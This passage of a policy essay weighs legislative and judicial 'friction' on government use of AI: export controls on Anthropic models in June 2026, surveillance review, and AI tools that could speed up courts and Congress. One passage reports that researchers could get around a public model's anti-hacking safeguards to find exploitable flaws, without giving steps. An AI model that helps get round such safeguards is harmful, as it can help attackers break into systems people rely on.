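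Selective friction is a good answer here, because it can spare programs such as broadband grants, which can't be used to arrest anyone. Even Bagley's essay supports it, quoting two scholars who describe agencies that conduct surveillance and use force as the greatest threat to liberty and, from the standpoint of democratic governance, the least regulated. The United States may therefore have put much of its friction in the wrong place. A company needs several reviews to upgrade a rural radio mast with federal money, while most cities have no ordinance requiring the council to review how police use number-plate cameras.

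Pahlka's argument still matters when drafting a selective rule, because cautious officials tend to apply rules more broadly than they were written. After early guidance on the risks of AI, one health official told researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic data analysis. A law about police AI could likewise lead a hospital's lawyers to delay software that reads X-rays. To prevent this, a statute would have to list the uses it covers, as O'Keefe's does, and state plainly that other uses need no approval under it.

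### Attackers who need no permission

Hamilton's case for a fast executive is strongest against foreign attackers, who don't wait for a legislature to act. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both want AI that can find flaws in software. In June 2026 the US government tried to keep this capability from foreign attackers, but its attempt also took it from defenders.

The models were Anthropic's Fable 5, which was available to the public with safeguards against hacking, and the related Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards. They feared that attackers could use the model to find unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them.

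| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts selected partners from the rule for Mythos 5, including US organisations that defend critical infrastructure |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |

The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched the models off completely because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

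Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, a demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws, other public models could do the same, and defenders used this ability every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check its claims.

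American organisations that defend critical infrastructure had to wait 14 days for an exemption. Payne (2026), in *US weaponises AI IoT Cybersecurity Testing*, reports that many makers of internet-connected devices had planned to test their products' security with the two models. The order did not affect criminals who used other models. Anthropic knew of no harmful result from the technique, and nobody appears to have counted the flaws that went unfixed in the meantime, so it is unclear whether the order did more good than harm.

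Supporters of capability friction can fairly say they would not have issued this order, because it let the executive limit everybody else, and they want to limit what the state does to its own people. The order also received little review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that the government had not made it public.

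Its legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had advised in three earlier opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the controls lasted only 18 days, less time than a court usually needs to consider a preliminary injunction.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. The department can bring the controls back. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

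### Limits that one state places on another

A state can also try to protect its lead by keeping AI from its rivals. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that this drives foreign customers to Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai released one of these, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order. The paper treats the release as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so the order can have influenced only the release's timing and marketing.

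They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between models, so its users are probably quicker to try cheap alternatives than most customers. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States can keep capable AI to itself.

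Controls on chips have had gaps as well. Chinese companies got around a ban on shipping advanced chips to China by using them remotely (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). A new Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule covers hardware, not models, and it is too early to judge its effect.

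Rivalry with other states is a good reason not to delay the defence of power stations and hospitals, but a much weaker reason to skip review of domestic surveillance. Requiring American police to ask a judge before scanning a crowd doesn't help a foreign army, though it might help a foreign spy in that crowd. That risk is why the permission rules for wiretaps and face recognition have emergency exceptions.

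Supporters of friction also can't assume that rivals will accept similar limits. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already regulates AI, and that developers had filed more than 700 models with its internet regulator by the end of 2025. Those rules govern companies that offer AI to the public, so they don't show that Chinese police or intelligence agencies have to wait to use AI.

### Adopting everything at once

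AI continues to improve even if a government keeps it out of its agencies for years. Vaintrob calls the result a "time bomb". An agency that adopts AI gradually can train its staff, test each system and correct its rules. If it waits, it may install much more powerful systems in a hurry after a crisis or a change of president. By then, fewer companies may be selling them, and the agency will have less experience to help it judge them.

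A sudden jump in the number of AI systems a state uses can also overwhelm review. Suppose a ministry wants ten AI systems and a court needs three months to examine each, one at a time. If the ministry adopts one every six months, the court finishes each review before the next system arrives. If a ban holds back all ten for five years and a new government then switches them on on the same day, the court needs thirty months to examine them all, and the last system runs for twenty-seven months before its review starts.

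There is little direct evidence of such a jump. The nearest American example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which pushed AI into federal agencies in 2025. A report quoted in The Jackpot's *How DOGE’s Modernization Mission May Have Inadvertently Undermined Federal AI Adoption* concludes that DOGE's burst of activity "may have done more to undermine technology adoption than facilitate it". Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* argues that DOGE's vision had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public. Both sources judge that sudden adoption went badly, but they don't establish that earlier caution caused it. A new administration determined to cut staff might have acted the same way in agencies that already used AI well.

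Pahlka has better evidence that inexperience hurts in a crisis, though it concerns ordinary computer systems. In the summer of 2020 she worked with California's employment department, which was struggling to handle unemployment claims during the pandemic. None of its 5,000 staff understood how all its systems worked together, and it had spent eleven years trying to buy a new system.

Experience matters less as a safeguard when an agency's work is coercive. The National Security Agency was among the most technically skilled organisations in the world when it began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and that skill made the programme possible without making it lawful. A later government also inherits any databases its predecessor has linked, and can start searching them for critics on its first day. Vaintrob herself accepts that steady adoption might make officials less alert to the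 risks or more eager to automate.

The delayed jump is therefore a strong argument against holding back benefits and health systems, and a weaker one against delaying surveillance systems. O'Keefe's scheme is meant to combine the advantages of both approaches by letting agencies build and test systems for protected uses before Congress approves them. But a fully tested surveillance system is the easiest kind to switch on in an emergency. An agency could reduce this danger by testing on invented records, so that its staff could learn how the system fails without connecting it to the real databases.

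Vaintrob also proposes standby teams of outside experts who could join the government in a crisis, with tools they had prepared in advance. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* objects that agencies would still have to approve the tools, buy them and train staff, which might take as long as developing their own.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Selective friction needs a list of coercive uses. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* offers a reasonable starting point by naming military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement work. The list would clearly include drone strikes and exclude hospital appointment systems, but many other systems have both coercive and non-coercive uses.

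**Health records.** Software that links patients' addresses, treatments and payments can catch fraudulent bills and find people who are missing out on care. Immigration officers could use the same linked records to find people to deport. In June 2025 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, gave immigration officials personal data on millions of enrollees. That transfer didn't depend on AI, but AI could make future transfers far more useful to immigration officials by matching the records to other databases.

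A rule that exempted all health agencies would miss this use, while a rule that covered all health data would delay treatment. A legislature could instead let the health agency use its software freely, but require a judge's permission before any other agency used the results to arrest, deport or prosecute someone. The permission rule would also have to cover penalties the health agency imposes itself, such as cutting off insurance, because a patient who loses coverage when software wrongly flags a claim may suffer more than someone who spends a night in jail.

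Even software that only summarises documents can influence who gets investigated. Carvao points out in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors* that an agency that changes suppliers may also change what its system notices, plays down or misses. A legislature can't reasonably require permission for every summary, so any list of uses that need permission will not cover some of this influence.

**Software flaws.** A government team that defends networks might use AI to search phone software for flaws. Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer makes everyone who installs the update safer, but the team could also pass it to the police or an intelligence agency, who could use it to break into phones. The June dispute over Fable 5 showed that a developer can't separate these uses by looking at the request, because an instruction to find and fix flaws also produces a list of flaws to attack.

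The US executive branch already has an internal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own use. A legislature could let the defensive team use AI without delay if the team had to report every flaw to the manufacturer within seven days and get a judge's permission to keep one secret. But the police could use a flaw to break into a journalist's phone in much less than seven days. The team would therefore have to keep its findings from the police and intelligence agencies until the manufacturer had released a fix.

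## Speeding up the reviewers instead

Under the timing condition, a legislature can protect review by making the state wait longer or by helping reviewers finish sooner. Faster review also avoids much of the harm that waiting causes. For example, patients suffer much less from the delay if a judge answers a health agency's request in an hour rather than a month. AI may make faster review possible, because courts and committees spend much of their time reading and drafting.

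O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to favour the executive unless someone intervenes. A president can direct every agency at once, while members of Congress first have to agree with one another. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that keeping the branches in balance may require "differential acceleration", meaning that AI would have to improve faster in the legislature and especially the courts than in the executive. They present most of their ideas as research questions, not finished designs.

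### Review inside the government's own systems

Some of these ideas would change the executive's software. An agency's AI could send live updates to a congressional committee, comply automatically with the committee's subpoenas, or report abuses to it as a human whistleblower might. These disclosures would let Congress start its review earlier, which helps even if Congress works no faster.

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. If software had controlled the handover of deported Venezuelans in March 2025, it could have stopped the handover on receiving Judge Boasberg's order. But the government disputed whether his spoken or written order counted, so someone would have had to settle that first. The software would also need a way to recognise forged orders.

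They also ask whether AI could audit a secret system without revealing sensitive information. A committee might ask how many Americans' messages an agency had searched, and an auditing model inside the agency's network would send back only the number. A similar model could check every FISA court application against the FBI's supporting file, whereas the inspector general could review only a small sample. Either audit would fail if the agency could choose which records the model received.

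### Equal AI for the other side

Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. He suggests basing this right on the Administrative Procedure Act, due process or the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer. These legal bases would protect different people. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions, so it would not help someone facing deportation or the loss of a benefit. Due process covers more cases, but courts would have to decide how much AI a fair process requires.

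The right would speed up review by helping people find the weak points in a case against them within hours. It would also act as friction, because an agency that wanted to use a restricted model against the public would have to give its opponents something equally good or not use the model.

Giving both sides the same model would not make them equal, though. The agency holds the records, and it can run thousands of copies of a model for months before the other person knows there is a case. A detainee without a phone can't consult a model at all. Amodei's company would also gain customers if governments had to provide AI to everyone they prosecuted or fined, although that doesn't make the right unfair.

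### Better scrutiny in place of slow procedure

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could let the United States drop some of its slower procedures. Judges usually can't tell whether an agency has its science right, so they check whether it kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Agencies protect themselves by writing more. A recent revision that changed one number, the national limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble.

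If AI made such records easy to understand, courts and Congress could examine more of the decision itself. How much this would help depends on the kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine rulings on individuals | Whether a claimant counts as disabled | Help decide, explain refusals and find inconsistent rulings |
| Technical rules | An air-quality standard | Explain the record and identify the assumptions that matter |
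| Choices between values | How to weigh privacy against security | Set out the tradeoffs and leave the choice to people |

AI helps most with routine rulings. A court that makes an agency fix its software improves every case the software handles, whereas correcting one biased official leaves thousands of others unchanged. For technical rules, congressional staff could use AI to question the record in plain language, for example by asking how the result would change if the agency put a different value on a life saved.

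Caputo thinks no technical system can give democratic approval to a choice between values. Whether police should be able to search every camera in a city is such a choice, so AI helps least with the decisions capability friction mainly concerns. It could help more with checking whether a particular search followed a rule legislators had already made.

Caputo would require agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on for rules or rulings, recording its purpose, test results, known faults and changes. If an update significantly changed who received a benefit, the agency would have to give notice and explain the change. Courts would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had verified the agency's testing.

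Caputo admits that this sounds like more procedure, but replies that one audit can cover a very large number of decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the government's work. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Even if it succeeds, Caputo would keep procedures that let the public take part or make officials deliberate.

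The auditors' independence has mattered more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress limit the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, with an exception only for the Federal Reserve. A president might now be able to fire the head of an audit agency over a critical finding. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a safer choice.

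### What legislatures and courts do with AI now

PSA Parliaments, a network of academics who study legislatures, describes a "pacing problem" inside government, in which executives adopt AI early and legislatures are slow to scrutinise it. By Caputo's count, US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Legislatures use AI too, but mainly for office work. About 88 percent of parliaments report using it, according to preliminary figures in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026). In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a survey of European Union parliaments from early 2026, thirty chambers said what their AI tools were for.

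| Purpose | Chambers |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research | 16 |
| Translation | 14 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |

Of 33 chambers that answered a separate question, 24 had saved time on drafting or research. But 26 named accuracy or reliability as a main challenge.

The US House of Representatives banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, then adopted it about a year and a half later, according to FedScoop. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House planned to offer up to 6,000 licences for a year. The Senate has since approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT. Its memo, published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, suggests using Copilot for drafting, summaries, talking points and research.

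The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Congress's adoption of AI as quick and broad, with little oversight. But Wilson (2026) told a House committee in March that adoption outside Congress far outpaced the House's efforts, and asked for $500,000 to speed up the House's approval of new technology. Both can be right, since a legislature can adopt chatbots quickly and still have few tools for examining an agency's systems.

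Reviewers also depend on their suppliers. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that one parliament had to find and test a replacement at short notice after a provider switched off its model. The executive can also cut off access to a model. A committee using Anthropic's Fable 5 for an inquiry would have lost it during the export controls of June 2026.

AI has already led to errors in an emergency court ruling, the kind that most needs speed. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, issued a temporary restraining order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. Wingate later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used an AI tool while drafting the order, and that it went out before the usual checks. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a court that skips its checks to save time will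 miss the ones that remain.

### Reading time and bargaining time

Reviewers do two kinds of work, processing and judgment. Processing consists of reading, searching and drafting, and AI can do much of it. Judgment includes persuading colleagues, striking bargains, organising opposition and deciding what is right. The US House spent 1,476 hours on public hearings and committee drafting sessions in the first half of 2026, according to the House CAO's *CAO Semiannual Report* (2026). Software could summarise all of those sessions in minutes, but members still have to question each witness at speaking pace.

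For a rough sense of scale, Congress passed the law ending the bulk collection of Americans' phone records 727 days after a newspaper first reported the collection.

| Period | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June to 29 October 2013 | 146 | Members learn the facts and draft a bill |
| 29 October 2013 to 23 January 2014 | 86 | A federal privacy board investigates and reports |
| 23 January to 22 May 2014 | 119 | House members negotiate changes and pass the bill |
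| 22 May to 18 November 2014 | 180 | Senators negotiate, but supporters fall two votes short of the 60 they need |
| 18 November 2014 to 2 June 2015 | 196 | A new Congress negotiates again and passes the law |

If the first two periods count entirely as processing, that work took 232 days, or 32 percent of the total. If AI had made it ten times faster, Congress would have saved 209 days and still needed 518, or about seventeen months.

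Even this estimate probably overstates how much AI would have helped. On 24 July 2013, seven weeks after the first report, the House voted on an amendment to end bulk collection and rejected it by 217 votes to 205. The text was ready, but supporters needed seven opponents to change their minds. A deadline probably did more to get the new law passed than faster drafting could have. The legal authority for the programme expired at the end of May 2015, and the Senate passed the law two days later.

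Faster processing could help more with an emergency court order. On the day of the deportation flights, Judge Boasberg waited about six hours for a 5 p.m. hearing. If AI had halved both sides' preparation time, a 2 p.m. hearing could have produced the order by 3:45, an hour and forty minutes before the first plane left, though officials might have responded by sending the plane earlier. But the judge could not have learned from AI about flights that officials were keeping secret.

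AI can also give reviewers more to read, which could cancel out the time they save by reading faster. The Italian Senate told COSAC that it feared people would use AI to obstruct proceedings, for instance by generating thousands of amendments. Caputo notes that AI-written comments already flood consultations on federal rules.

### Disagreement that software cannot settle

Some researchers hope AI can speed up judgment as well. Google DeepMind researchers tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements combining a group's views, on more than 5,700 people discussing divisive questions such as Brexit and immigration. Participants preferred its statements to those by human writers, and their opinions moved closer together.

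Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects that the designers had decided in advance that agreement was the goal. She follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as security and freedom, conflict in ways that discussion cannot resolve. Democracy lets the losing side keep its standing and try again, but people whose views an algorithm smooths away have no such chance. Wichers accepts AI that informs a political argument and leaves the decision to people. In Japan's 2026 election, for example, the new party Team Mirai used a chatbot to answer more than 38,000 questions and gather over 6,000 suggestions. The party then chose its own positions, and voters could reject them.

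Wichers thinks the problem is inherent in systems that optimise for consensus. A designer could avoid part of it by asking a model for the best statement of each side instead of one joint statement. That would help legislators understand a dispute, but they would still have to settle it.

Farrell and Han (2025) make a different objection in *AI and Democratic Publics*. They argue that people form their political views in lasting groups, where they learn to compromise because they expect to deal with one another again. Doctors, patients and donor families in the United States took ten years to agree on an algorithm for allocating kidneys. In Minnesota, organisers from a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and others met for four hours every other Monday. The coalition survived a bitter split over abortion in 2022 and helped pass major social legislation the next year.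 An AI model could have summarised every meeting, but the members needed the time together to learn to trust one another.

Weinberg (2026) is more hopeful in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, and argues that AI can support structured discussion among tens of thousands of people. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. Translation and plain-language summaries could also bring in people who are usually left out of meetings. But Weinberg warns that a summary of 10,000 comments may omit the 200 that raise a problem for one immigrant neighbourhood, and that rushing 50,000 responses through AI in two days skips the reflection that makes discussion worthwhile.

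AI may be able to shorten organising opposition more than any other part of judgment. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) argues that AI can't create democratic commitment but might make it easier for citizens to coordinate. AI could find everyone affected by a new police system and draft their objections in an afternoon. This would help most where people already care about an issue and only lack a way to find one another.

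### When faster review can replace a wait

These limits fit into the timing condition. Let P be the days a reviewer spends on processing, J the days spent on judgment, and s the factor by which AI speeds up processing. Review time is R = P/s + J, so it can never fall below J. If R exceeds the review window of W days, the state must wait an extra P/s + J − W days.

The table's figures for the first two cases are invented, and the third case uses the 232 and 495 days from the phone-records law.

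| Case | P | J | W | Extra wait today | Extra wait if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit cut with 30 days' notice | 35 | 5 | 30 | 10 days | None |
| The interior ministry's list of 40,000 demonstrators, with notice | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 9.75 days | 4.35 days |
| A surveillance programme that Congress learns of 90 days ahead | 232 | 495 | 90 | 637 days | 428 days |

Faster review can replace friction in the first case because most of the work is reading and the claimant gets notice. The same is true of many licences and of checks on whether police followed an existing warrant.

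The demonstrators need the ministry to wait, because otherwise it finishes before any judge has heard both sides. They also need faster processing, without which the wait must be more than twice as long. Congress would need more than a year even with AI, so a legislature that wanted to review surveillance programmes before they began would have to require permission or set a deadline that forced members to bargain sooner. Neither faster tools nor a longer wait helps if legislators don't want to oversee the executive, and Caputo says AI cannot make them do so.

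The form of friction also determines who benefits when review speeds up. If a statute required a fixed 14-day wait and AI cut the court's work from 10 days to 4.6, the ministry would still wait more than nine days after winning its case. Under a permission rule, the ministry could go ahead as soon as the judge approved.
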